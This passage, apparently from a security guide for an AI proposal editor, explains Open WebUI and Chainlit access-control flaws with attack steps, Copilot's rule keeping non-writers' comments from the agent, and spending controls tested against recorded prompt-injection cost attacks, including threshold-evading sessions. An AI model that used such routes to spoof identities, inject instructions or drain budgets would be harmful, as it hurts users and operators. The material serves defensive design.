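For every Open WebUI flaw in the table, the first version after the affected range fixes it. The descriptions come from the project's advisories, most of them republished by OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. The advisories show that the flaws existed, but they don't show that anyone used them against real users.

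### Identifying the account

After login, the service gives the browser a session cookie and records which account the cookie belongs to. The caller can put any account number in the body of a request, so that number doesn't prove which account the caller is logged in to.

A service can authenticate a user correctly and still attribute their request to someone else. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2756* (2026) describes how this happened with feedback in Open WebUI. The server put the user's ID from the login in a new feedback record, then copied every field of the request into that record, including fields that the feedback form didn't define. If the request contained a user ID, that ID replaced the correct one, because Python keeps the last value when a dictionary repeats a key.

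Elsewhere in the program, the developers copied the request first and then added the server's values, which is safe. The advisory suggests that order as the smallest fix. It also suggests dropping unexpected fields or, as the most secure option, setting each field by name. An earlier flaw of the same kind let users create folders in other people's accounts. Open WebUI fixed it in version 0.9.0, but the feedback flaw remained until 0.9.5.

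In Open WebUI, false ratings could distort a leaderboard of models, and administrators saw those ratings attributed to the wrong person. The same mistake could do more harm in the proposal editor, where the service limits each edit to what the comment's author could have changed. A subcontractor who could submit a comment under the owner's ID would get the owner's edit scope. If the service also used ratings to improve a shared system prompt, one account could submit ratings under many users' IDs. Manipulated scores did the most damage in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

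Sessions also need an ownership check. Before version 2.10.1, Chainlit let a browser resume an interrupted session by presenting its ID, but did not check whose session it was. According to *CVE-2026-56104* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, someone without an account could use a valid session ID to take over a signed-in user's permissions and tools. The flaw scored 8.2, higher than any in the table. According to Chainlit's release notes, republished by NewReleases, the fix checks session ownership on reconnection. An editor with long rounds will probably need reconnection, since a phone can easily lose its connection while the model is writing.

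### Confirming the right to edit

Open WebUI before 0.9.0 had the kind of flaw that would let one firm refine another firm's draft. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2726* (2026) explains that a user could send a request with their own valid key and the ID of someone else's conversation, and the server would continue that conversation. The server authenticated the caller but did not check whether the caller owned the conversation. The attack worked only if both users had access to the same model.

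The fix checks whether the requester owns the conversation and returns "not found" to anyone who is neither the owner nor an administrator. This reply avoids confirming that the conversation exists.

The attacker first has to know a long, random ID, which makes the attack harder than changing 123 to 124. But the ID was in the conversation's web address, which people don't protect as they protect passwords, and a shared link or a screenshot could reveal it. The service can also remove a former collaborator's permission at any time, but an owner can't take back an ID that the collaborator has written down.

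A user who can access an object doesn't necessarily have the right to change it. In CVE-2026-44569, Open WebUI showed the edit and delete buttons only to a message's author and to administrators. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2746* (2026) reports that the server required only read access to the channel, so a reader could send the request directly. The proposed fix requires the caller to be the author, an administrator or someone with write access to the channel. A closely related gap remained after that fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-44571* reports that, until version 0.8.6, read permission was enough to change other people's messages in standard channels.

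A flaw in Open WebUI's shared notes is closer to what could go wrong with a draft. OSV's *GHSA-vrfh-rj4q-rmhr* (2026) describes the attack in these steps:

1. The owner shares a note with a colleague who may only read it.
2. The colleague opens the note. The server checks for read permission and adds the colleague to the live editing session.
3. The colleague sends a change directly to the server. The server checks only that the colleague is in the session, applies the change to the copy in memory and shows it to everyone.
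4. The owner's editor saves the note, perhaps automatically. The server confirms that the owner may write to it and stores the colleague's text.

The server checked write permission before saving, but by then it was checking the owner's permission. This is an example of the confused deputy problem that doesn't involve a language model. In a proposal editor with the same flaw, the damage could start before anyone saved, because pressing "refine" might send the altered copy to the model. Any instruction the colleague had added would then reach the model as part of the owner's draft. The service therefore has to check write permission both when it receives each change and when it saves the result.

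### Checking every other identifier

A caller authorized to edit draft 123 can still send the ID of a version or comment that belongs to draft 124. Open WebUI had this problem in the version history of saved prompts. The server checked whether the caller could access the prompt named in the request, then fetched history entries by ID without checking that they belonged to that prompt.

Miggo's *CVE-2026-54015*, which reproduces the project's advisory, lists three operations with this mistake: comparing two versions, restoring an old version and deleting one. A fourth operation, which displayed a single history entry, already had the right check. An attacker could specify their own prompt in a restore request along with a version of the victim's prompt, then read the victim's text in their own account. The attacker needed the ID of the victim's history entry, and according to the advisory,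 the severity depends on how easily such IDs leak.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on 23 June, and its record, *CVE-2026-54015* (2026), lists 0.9.6 as the fixed version. NVD had not scored the flaw, so the 6.4 in the table comes from the *CVE-2026-54015* record kept by CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team.

The recommended fix for comparing and deleting is to search by both the version ID and the draft ID. In the proposal editor, the code would always query the database for "version 7 of draft 123", not "version 7" alone. If version 7 doesn't belong to draft 123, the database returns nothing, so developers don't have to remember to add a separate check.

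Comment numbers need the same treatment. If the service fetched comments by number alone, the subcontractor could ask the model to address a comment on another firm's proposal. The revised budget section might then paraphrase that firm's information, which a search for exact text would miss.

Chainlit has a similar flaw, and the latest records show no fix. *Chainlit Feedback Endpoints Missing Ownership Validation*, from the security company VulnCheck, reports that in versions up to 2.12.0 a signed-in user could change or delete someone else's feedback by supplying its ID, and so corrupt the ratings that developers use to evaluate models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-82290* (2026), published on 28 August, cites VulnCheck's notice and an issue on Chainlit's tracker, but no advisory from the project. Snyk's *chainlit@2.12.0* lists no fixed version, and HOL's *CVE-2026-82290* still had no report of a fix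 on 13 October. Developers who build on Chainlit should therefore add the ownership check themselves, or block requests to change and delete feedback.

Some requests also name a tool or a model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45350*, Open WebUI versions before 0.8.6 let a caller run any tool on the server by naming it, and ran the tool with the server's stored credentials. In the proposal editor, such a flaw would let an invited commenter email the proposal to the client.

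OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2758* (2026) reports that Open WebUI let any signed-in user supply a setting meant only for internal use and then call models that administrators had restricted. In the proposal editor, a trial user could exploit such a flaw to switch from a cheap model to an expensive one, which would directly increase the bill.

### Checking again before saving

A user's permissions can change while the model is working. One revision may take a minute, and an automatic loop may run much longer, so the owner could remove the subcontractor from draft 123 after the first check but before the save.

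Open WebUI had a flaw of this kind in live connections. According to the threat feed CraftedSignal, a former administrator could keep reading and changing other people's notes for as long as an old connection stayed open, because the server kept using the role it had stored when the connection began. Removing the role affected only ordinary web requests, so the administrators who removed it would have thought the person was locked out.

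The service also has to confirm that it is writing to the right place. Open WebUI can write a model's reply into a message in a channel. In version 0.9.5, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3605* (2026), the server skipped its ownership check for channel requests and wrote the reply into whichever message the caller named, even one in a private channel the caller couldn't open. The original author's name stayed on the message, so the new text seemed to come from that person. If the model call failed, the server replaced the message with the error text.

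Version 0.9.6 added a check, but when a user asked several models to reply at once, each into a different message, the server checked only the first message. An attacker could put one of their own messages first and the victim's second. Version 0.10.0 checks every message when the request arrives. Just before writing, it looks up the target message again and writes nothing if that message is missing or belongs to another channel.

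That last lookup is the part most worth copying, because it protects the write even if an earlier check has a gap, provided it tests the right condition. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87994* (2026) describes a later flaw in the same feature, with a severity of 4.3. Until version 0.11.1, the server checked that the message was in the caller's channel but not that the caller had written it, so members could overwrite one another's messages.

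In at least five releases (0.6.19, 0.8.6, 0.9.6, 0.10.0 and 0.11.1), Open WebUI changed its rules on who may alter a message, partly because there was more than one route to the same data. The developers had fixed a flaw in the ordinary route for editing messages, but the chat feature used different code, so the fix didn't cover it. A proposal editor will also have several routes, such as typing, refining, restoring a version and accepting a suggestion. All of them should call one shared function that takes the account, the action and the object, and decides whether to allow the change.

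Open WebUI publishes detailed advisories, while a company that runs a closed service can fix the same mistake without telling anyone. This record therefore doesn't mean that Open WebUI is less secure than other products.

For draft 123, the final check should cover the caller's current permission and the draft's current version. If someone else has edited the budget section since the model received it, saving the revision would erase their work, so the service should offer the revision as a suggestion instead. The check and the save should happen in one database transaction, or the permission could change between them. The service still needs the first check because it will already owe the provider for the round by the time the final check runs.

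### Charging the account that made the request

Authentication helps limit cost abuse by giving the service an account it can charge and restrict, and a record of who ran which rounds. Without a login, the service has to identify users mostly by network address. An attacker can switch addresses, and everyone in a small firm may share one, so blocking an address can miss the attacker and stop honest users.

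A login requirement would stop a caller without an account from running a script that sends 2,000 rounds an hour. It would do less against someone who can open a hundred free trials, because their usage would be split among a hundred accounts and the service would have nobody to charge for it.

The service should charge the account identified in the first step. If it charged the draft's owner for every round, the subcontractor could use up the owner's allowance. Many firms will want a single bill for everyone working on a proposal, which is fine as long as the service also counts each person's use separately. The charge must never depend on an account number in the request body, because an attacker could then choose who pays. Open WebUI's feedback form had a similar flaw.

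When the owner presses "address all comments", the owner is the caller, even if a subcontractor has posted 500 comments. The log should record how many tokens each commenter's text added to the prompt. Otherwise it will show a sudden rise in the owner's costs without showing the reason.

If someone steals a customer's session, the service records the thief's editing rounds as the victim's and charges the victim for them. Chainlit's session flaw would have had this effect. But the requests still go through the service, so its limits apply and it can end the session.

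Someone who steals the service's own key for the model provider can call the provider directly, bypassing the proposal editor's login, ownership checks and cap on rounds. These calls don't appear in the editor's logs, so the first sign may be the provider's usage page or the invoice. The key has to stay on the server because anyone can extract it from a web page or phone app. Prompt injection can expose it too, as Guan's attacks on coding agents and Microsoft's research on Claude Code Action showed. In a simple editor, ordinary code calls the provider, so the key doesn't need to be anywhere the model or its tools can read.

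### GitHub's write-access rule

An access check can also limit what the model reads. GitHub applies one to its Copilot cloud agent, which changes code in response to issues and comments. Only people with write access to a repository can set the agent to work, and GitHub says comments from anyone else are "never presented to the agent".

This rule is stricter than telling a model not to follow strangers' instructions. The model can't follow instructions in a comment that isn't in its prompt, however persuasive they are, and the service doesn't pay to process the comment.

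The rule still holds for ordinary requests to the agent, but it is only a default for automations, a newer feature that repositories can set up to start the agent when a particular event occurs. Since August, that event can be a new comment containing text the maintainer has chosen, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). GitHub says in its guide to automations that they ignore events from people without write access by default, but that a repository can opt in to allow those events. A maintainer who changes the setting could let a stranger start a run and presumably expose the agent to the stranger's text.

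The rule is also stricter for comments than for issues. Guan's hostile text was in an issue that a maintainer had assigned to Copilot, so the person who started the work had write access even though the author of the text did not.

GitHub keeps a clearer record of who made each change than an editor that credits every revision to its owner. It names Copilot as the author of a change and the developer who requested it as co-author, and links the change to a log of the agent's session. The person who asked for a pull request can't approve it. The agent can't merge its own work and can write to only one branch of the repository.

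For draft 123, checking write access to the whole document would be too coarse, because the subcontractor may edit the budget section. A rule based on the whole draft would either admit all the subcontractor's comments or exclude them all. The service can instead check access by section, so that when the model revises a section, it receives comments only from people who may edit that section. The model would then receive the subcontractor's comments when it revises the budget but not when it revises the payment details. A client who may view the proposal but not edit it would have to persuade the owner to pass on a request, which takes some of the owner's time.

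The service also needs to check the caller's right to read everything else in the prompt, including the owner's private remarks from earlier rounds.

### What a permitted user can still do

These checks control who may start a revision, which text it may use and where the result may go. They don't stop a permitted user from misusing those rights or bringing in hostile text.

For example, the subcontractor's request to cut the sentence that caps expenses passes every authentication and ownership check. Only a check on the revision's content, or a person who reads it, can catch the deletion.

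The owner can also inject instructions by accident. When the owner pastes in a client's brief that contains a hidden request for a discount, the service correctly identifies the owner, who is allowed to change every page. It has no record that the client wrote the brief, because the text arrived in the owner's request. A separate box for pasted material would let the service label the brief as someone else's work, but only if the owner used it.

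Even a correct ownership check doesn't limit the bill, because it applies to each request separately and doesn't count earlier ones.

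## Rate limits, budgets and stopping rules

To limit the bill, the service has to track each account's spending and refuse work that would exceed a limit. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make, or how much it can spend, in a given period. A stopping rule ends a loop that is already running. Ordinary code has to enforce both, because if a model decides when to stop, text in a draft or comment can influence that decision.

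### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose the proposal editor allows each account 100 refinement requests a day. If each request makes one model call with the latest draft, an account can spend up to about $3.80 a day at Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices. If each request triggers 65 calls, as the three-candidate design can when checks keep failing, it can spend $241. Lowering the limit to two requests a day would keep the worst case under $5, but it would also stop an honest owner after two small edits.

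Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested agent frameworks that limit the number of steps or turns. Given a budget of about half a cent, they overspent by up to 1,395% on an Anthropic model. Because the budget was so small, the percentage matters less than the cause, which was that the frameworks limited how often the model ran but not what each run cost.

### A token bucket that holds money

The token bucket is a standard algorithm for rate limits. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes it as a balance of tokens for each user that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request uses some of these tokens, resource-intensive actions use more, and the system refuses a request if too few remain. These tokens are permits, unrelated to the tokens providers use to measure text.

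The proposal editor can use dollars as the permits. Let $B$ be the capacity of the bucket and $r$ its refill rate. If the balance was $b$ after the last update and a time $t$ has passed, the new balance is

$$\min(B,\; b + rt)$$

An account starts any period with at most $B$ and gains at most $rT$ over a time $T$. If the balance can never go below zero, then

$$\text{spending over } T \le B + rT$$

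A $1 bucket that refills at $0.50 an hour limits spending to $1 + $0.50 × 24 = $13 in a day. An owner with a full bucket can run 26 single-call rounds in a row and then about 13 an hour, which is plenty for most people.

The same bucket allows $361 over 30 days, far more than a small firm is likely to pay for an editor. The service can add a monthly cap or refill the bucket more slowly. To find a limit that honest users rarely reach, it can first log the requests that a trial limit would block, while still letting them through. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at PayPal, whose internal gateway to language models serves more than 12,000 developers.

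A request limit is still useful alongside the bucket, because thirteen dollars buys about 340 cheap rounds, and each one is another chance to try a prompt injection. OWASP recommends rate limits partly because they slow down such attempts. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one per minute, which gives operators time to notice.

### Many accounts

Someone with $k$ accounts has $k$ buckets, so the bound becomes $k(B+rT)$. A hundred free trials with the bucket above allow $1,300 of spending a day. The attacker can spend the first $100 before any refill, because the buckets start full.

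Sign-up controls reduce $k$. Email verification does little, since addresses are free. Requiring a payment card makes accounts harder to get, but it also turns away some honest people who just want to try the editor. A gentler option is to give new accounts a smaller bucket. With a capacity of $0.20, a hundred new accounts could spend only $20 at once, and each honest newcomer could still run five rounds. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar policy, in which its customers may start with lower limits that rise as they build up a usage history.

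None of this gives a firm bound, because nobody knows how many accounts an attacker can open. OWASP therefore recommends a total cap across all users as well as limits for each. If trial accounts together may spend at most $C$ in a day, the loss is at most

$$\min\bigl(C,\; k(B+rT)\bigr)$$

A daily cap $C$ of $200 on total trial spending limits the service's trial losses to $200 a day, however many accounts the attacker has.

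### Simultaneous requests

All these bounds fail if the service checks the balance before a call and subtracts the cost afterwards. Suppose an account has $0.10 left and sends 20 requests at the same moment, each costing $0.10. The service sees a balance of $0.10 at every check, because no call has finished yet, and allows all 20. The account spends $2 and ends with a balance of −$1.90.

The remedy is to reserve the maximum cost first and settle later:

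1. The service calculates the most the call could cost from the length of the prompt, the maximum reply length and the model's prices.
2. In one database transaction, it checks that the balance covers this amount and subtracts it.
3. It makes the call with that maximum reply length.
4. It reads the actual usage from the provider's response and returns the difference to the balance.

The first of the 20 requests now reduces the balance to zero, and the service refuses the other 19. Step 2 has to be a single transaction, because otherwise two requests could both pass the check before either subtracted anything.

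In an ordinary round, the prompt has 4,100 tokens and the service might allow a reply of up to 4,000. On Sonnet 5.5, the service reserves 4.8 cents. If the reply has 3,000 tokens, the round costs 3.8 cents and the service returns one cent.

Khan compared the two methods with three agents running at once on a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. The program exceeded the budget in all 30 runs when it checked the budget first and recorded the cost later, but never when it used a lock and a reservation. The model's randomness was set to zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. The experiment therefore shows how the failure happens, but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

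It also shows that reservations can block honest users. Each reservation was 31 units, so the 60-unit budget had room for only one agent, even though two calls would actually have cost 46. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's tool brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call. That delay would hardly matter in a proposal editor where a revision takes a minute.

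The calculation in step 1 can also give too low a figure. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the maximum reply length doesn't cover. Developers need to check whether this applies to the model they use and, if the model has a separate reasoning limit, set it.

A call can also fail without a clear result, such as when the connection drops after the provider has started work. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that returns the reservation only if it is certain the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system charges the maximum. The proposal editor needs the same rule, or an attacker could disconnect early to run rounds without being charged.

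PayPal's gateway checks its spending rules before a call and records the cost after the response, so simultaneous calls could exceed a budget. That risk may be more acceptable for a company's own staff than for a public service's anonymous trial accounts.

### Limits inside one request

The service needs a limit on everything that can multiply within a request so that it can calculate the maximum cost to reserve. The settings below are examples for the proposal editor.

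| Limit | Example | Abuse it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per click | 3 | Criteria that no draft can meet |
| Model calls per round, including one retry | 3 | Feedback that makes every revision fail its checks |
| Prompt length | 10,000 tokens | Padded comments and long histories |
| Reply length | 4,000 tokens | Drafts that double in every round |
| Clicks running at once on one draft | 1 | Bursts of simultaneous requests |

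If $R$ is the number of rounds, $K$ the number of calls per round, $I$ and $O$ the longest prompt and reply, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token, one click costs at most

$$RK(I\,p_{\text{in}} + O\,p_{\text{out}})$$

On Sonnet 5.5 without caching, each call costs at most 6 cents, so a click with nine calls costs at most 54 cents. This bound holds only if the service also keeps the model fixed.

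Careless length limits can damage honest users' work. A reply that reaches the maximum length stops mid-sentence, and the provider still charges for it. The service should check the draft's length first and send a long proposal one section at a time. When a comment is too long, the service should tell the commenter instead of silently cutting the text.

Retries need a particularly low limit because they can run up costs even without an attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent, including one in which a user lost about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in the full collection, with 27 of 110 entries, though that collection also includes missing features that maintainers acknowledged. Khan searched public issue trackers for cost problems, so the collection shows that such accidents recur across many frameworks but not how common they are.

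A loop should often stop before it reaches these maximums. Code can end the loop when a revision is identical to the previous one or when the same exact check fails twice. A critic's opinion that the draft is almost finished is a poor reason to allow more rounds.

The service can reserve money for one call at a time or for the whole click. Reserving 54 cents for the whole click would leave too little in a $1 bucket for a second click, even on another draft. Reserving 6 cents per call avoids this, though the money may run out before the loop finishes. That is acceptable because every completed round leaves a whole draft, so the service can return the last version that passed its checks.

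### Do provider limits stop calls?

The service's own limits don't help if a bug disables them or someone steals the provider key. A spending limit at the provider covers both cases, but only if it stops calls once it is reached.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. A developer has to turn on enforcement for the organisation or the project. Enforcement hasn't always been available. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications at the time. A developer can cheaply check whether a limit is enforced by setting a very small one on a test project.

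Anthropic's monthly caps stop calls until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit, and customers can set lower limits for themselves or for separate workspaces. According to Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, a workspace that reaches its limit loses access until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a choice between budgets that only send alerts and caps that pause the service. AWS's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone don't stop spending, so a Bedrock customer who wants a hard limit has to add an enforcement step.

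Hard limits also don't stop spending immediately. OpenAI expects a small overshoot, and Google lets calls in progress finish and charges for them. Google's project caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer is responsible for the overage (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). At Sonnet 5.5 prices, a script that sends 2,000 requests an hour would spend about $13 in ten minutes if each request made one call, and about $800 if each made 65. Limits within each request therefore also reduce how far spending overshoots the provider's cap.

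A service needs a spending cap as well as the provider's rate limits. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer can send two million uncached input tokens a minute to Sonnet 5.5 and receive 400,000 output tokens. Usage at both limits costs $8 a minute, which would use up the tier's $500 monthly cap in just over an hour. A separate limit on sudden increases in usage would slow the spending at first, but a service that expects to spend $100 a month should set its own cap well below $500.

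### Four controls tested on recorded attacks

In their September 2026 study of agents that keep tool results in their prompts, Zhang and colleagues tested four controls, which limit prompt size, prompt growth between turns, repeated tool calls and total spending. The host, the application that calls the model, applies these controls before it sends the next prompt, so they don't require cooperation from the tool or the model provider.

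| Control | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the last turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
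| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule has two parts. If $p_t$ is the number of tokens in the prompt at turn $t$ and $\Delta p_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$, the rule stops the session when

$$\Delta p_t > \tau_{\text{abs}} \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\frac{\Delta p_t}{p_1} > \theta \;\text{ and }\; \Delta p_t > 2{,}000\right)$$

where $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ and $\theta$ are the two growth limits in the table. The 2,000-token minimum prevents the rule from reacting to small additions in a session that began with a very short prompt.

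Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three settings, and the controls stopped all of them. The growth rule triggered first in 40 of the 41. A plain limit of 20,000 prompt tokens, tested for comparison, also stopped the attacks, but on average it took effect in the fifth turn instead of the second or third. A small service could reasonably start with the plain limit because it is easy to explain and test.

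At the moderate setting, the growth rule triggered on only 2 of 1,050 benign runs (210 scenarios on each of five models). Both had unusually short first prompts, which made ordinary growth look large. However, none of the 1,050 runs lasted more than eight turns, and the test covered only the growth rule.

Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the limit on repeated calls, at its moderate setting, interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They revised the rule so that a long series of calls counts against the session only if the retained history is also growing suspiciously. The revised rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the controls still stopped all 41 attacks. Because the researchers used those 60 workflows to design the revision, the result is only weak evidence that the rule would leave other legitimate work alone. No control interrupted any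 of 12 other workflows, and nine tasks succeeded.

The unchanged $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of the 60. In a later comparison, 13 of 24 workflows succeeded with a fixed $0.10 limit, while 22 succeeded when the host could release up to $0.16 after checking that the agent had reached certain milestones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second group had more money available, so the result doesn't show that checking milestones helped. The fixed limit was also wasteful, because all nine workflows it interrupted had completed nine of their ten milestones.

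The proposal editor can't copy these settings, because an honest owner's spending would exceed $0.10 in the third single-call round on Sonnet 5.5, even without any history in the prompt.

### Why replay is weak evidence

The attacks in the replay couldn't react to these controls because they were recorded in sessions without them. Even the attacks that grew on a schedule never checked the state of the defence. An attacker who knows the moderate settings could add 9,999 tokens per turn, one fewer than the growth limit allows. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that published defences against prompt injection have failed badly against attackers who adapt to them.

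Zhang and colleagues constructed seven sessions with the thresholds in mind, most of them designed to avoid the growth rule. One of these added 9,999 tokens per turn, and the prompt-size limit stopped it in the third turn. None of the seven cost more than $0.105 before a control stopped it. But the researchers wrote these sessions themselves and tested them offline, so no attacker could try again after a failure. In a live test, the controls stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and the provider rejected the other two because their requests were too large. The live test confirms that the controls work in a running program but doesn't show that they withstand an attacker who studies them.

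The spending limit depends least on predicting the attacker, because it requires only adding up the cost correctly, not recognising an attack. An adaptive attacker can spend right up to the limit and then start a new session, so each account needs a limit as well as each session. Zhang and colleagues' version stops the next call only after spending has passed the threshold, which explains why the most expensive constructed session went half a cent over. Reserving budget before each call would close that gap.

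### Keeping, deleting or compressing history

Limits on prompt size force the service to decide what to do with earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on two providers. The first kept every earlier tool result in full. The second replaced earlier results with placeholders. The third used ordinary code, with no extra model call, to replace each one with a short summary of its facts.

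On tasks where each new result repeated the earlier facts, keeping all the old results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing them. On 12 tasks where the agent needed the old results, it succeeded on only two with each provider when they were deleted. When they were compressed, it succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

Compression was the best of the three policies here, but the tasks suited it. They involved simple operations such as adding numbers or taking a majority vote, so code could tell which facts mattered. Comments on a proposal are less predictable, and a program can't easily tell that "the client hated the last version" matters in round nine and "nice work" doesn't.

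Leaving old drafts out of the prompt is still the easiest way to cut the proposal editor's costs. Code can then record who asked for what in each earlier round, using one line per round.

### Few tools have their own limits

A service shouldn't rely on connected tools to limit costs. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that carries their messages. They looked for four kinds of safeguard and found at least one working in 17 repositories. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four safeguards.

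This is weaker evidence about the applications that call those tools, because the audit didn't cover the hosts or any limits set outside the source code. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, the maintainers closed the report because they think the host should limit what returns to the model. That division of work is fair, since a tool has no access to the rest of the prompt or the remaining budget. The developers of the proposal editor therefore have to write these limits themselves.

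### When a budget locks out its owner

An attacker can use up a shared budget to lock other people out. Suppose everyone who works on draft 123 shares $5 a day. On the morning of the client's deadline, the subcontractor runs expensive rounds until the money is gone. The bill stays within its limit, but the owner can't use the editor to finish the proposal. Zhang and colleagues note the same tradeoff in their attacks, where a session budget stops runaway spending but interrupts the task.

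Separate budgets reduce this risk. If the owner has $3 and two collaborators have $1 each, nobody can use up anyone else's share, though money may go unused when a collaborator is away. A common compromise is to give each user a limit within a larger shared pool. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes this arrangement, where a user can reach their own limit before the pool runs out. But if the individual limits add up to more than the pool, several accounts can empty it together, and one attacker may control several accounts.

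A separate budget for each draft limits the damage from an attack on one draft. If hostile text in draft 123 keeps an automatic loop running until that draft's budget runs out, the owner can still revise draft 124. The service can check each round against both the user's limit and the draft's limit, and refuse the round if it would exceed either.

Very small budgets can block users even when there is no attacker. When Khan divided the 60 units equally among the three agents, each got 20. A reservation needed 31, so none could start. Every share has to cover at least one ordinary round at its maximum cost.

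Separate budgets don't protect the owner from the subcontractor's 500 comments, because the owner starts the round and pays for it. The service also needs to limit how much processing any one commenter can cause, for example by handling at most 20 comments per person per click. It can show the owner the estimated cost before processing the rest.

If trial accounts and paying customers share one service-wide cap, a hundred fake trials can use it up and stop everyone's work. The service should give trials their own cap and, where the provider allows it, their own project or workspace with a separate spending limit and API key.

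How long a lockout lasts depends on the kind of limit. The $0.50-an-hour bucket refills enough for one ordinary round in about six minutes, while a provider's monthly cap can block the service for weeks unless someone intervenes. After an administrator lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand, it doesn't trigger again that month unless the administrator also raises its amount. Someone who restores the service during an attack could therefore leave it without a working cap for the rest of the month.

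A limit can also block only the most expensive work. In PayPal's gateway, an employee who has used up the budget for one family of models can keep working with others. When the main budget runs out, the proposal editor could offer a cheaper model, with its own small budget, for spelling and short edits. The owner should always be able to open the draft and edit it by hand, since that needs no model call.
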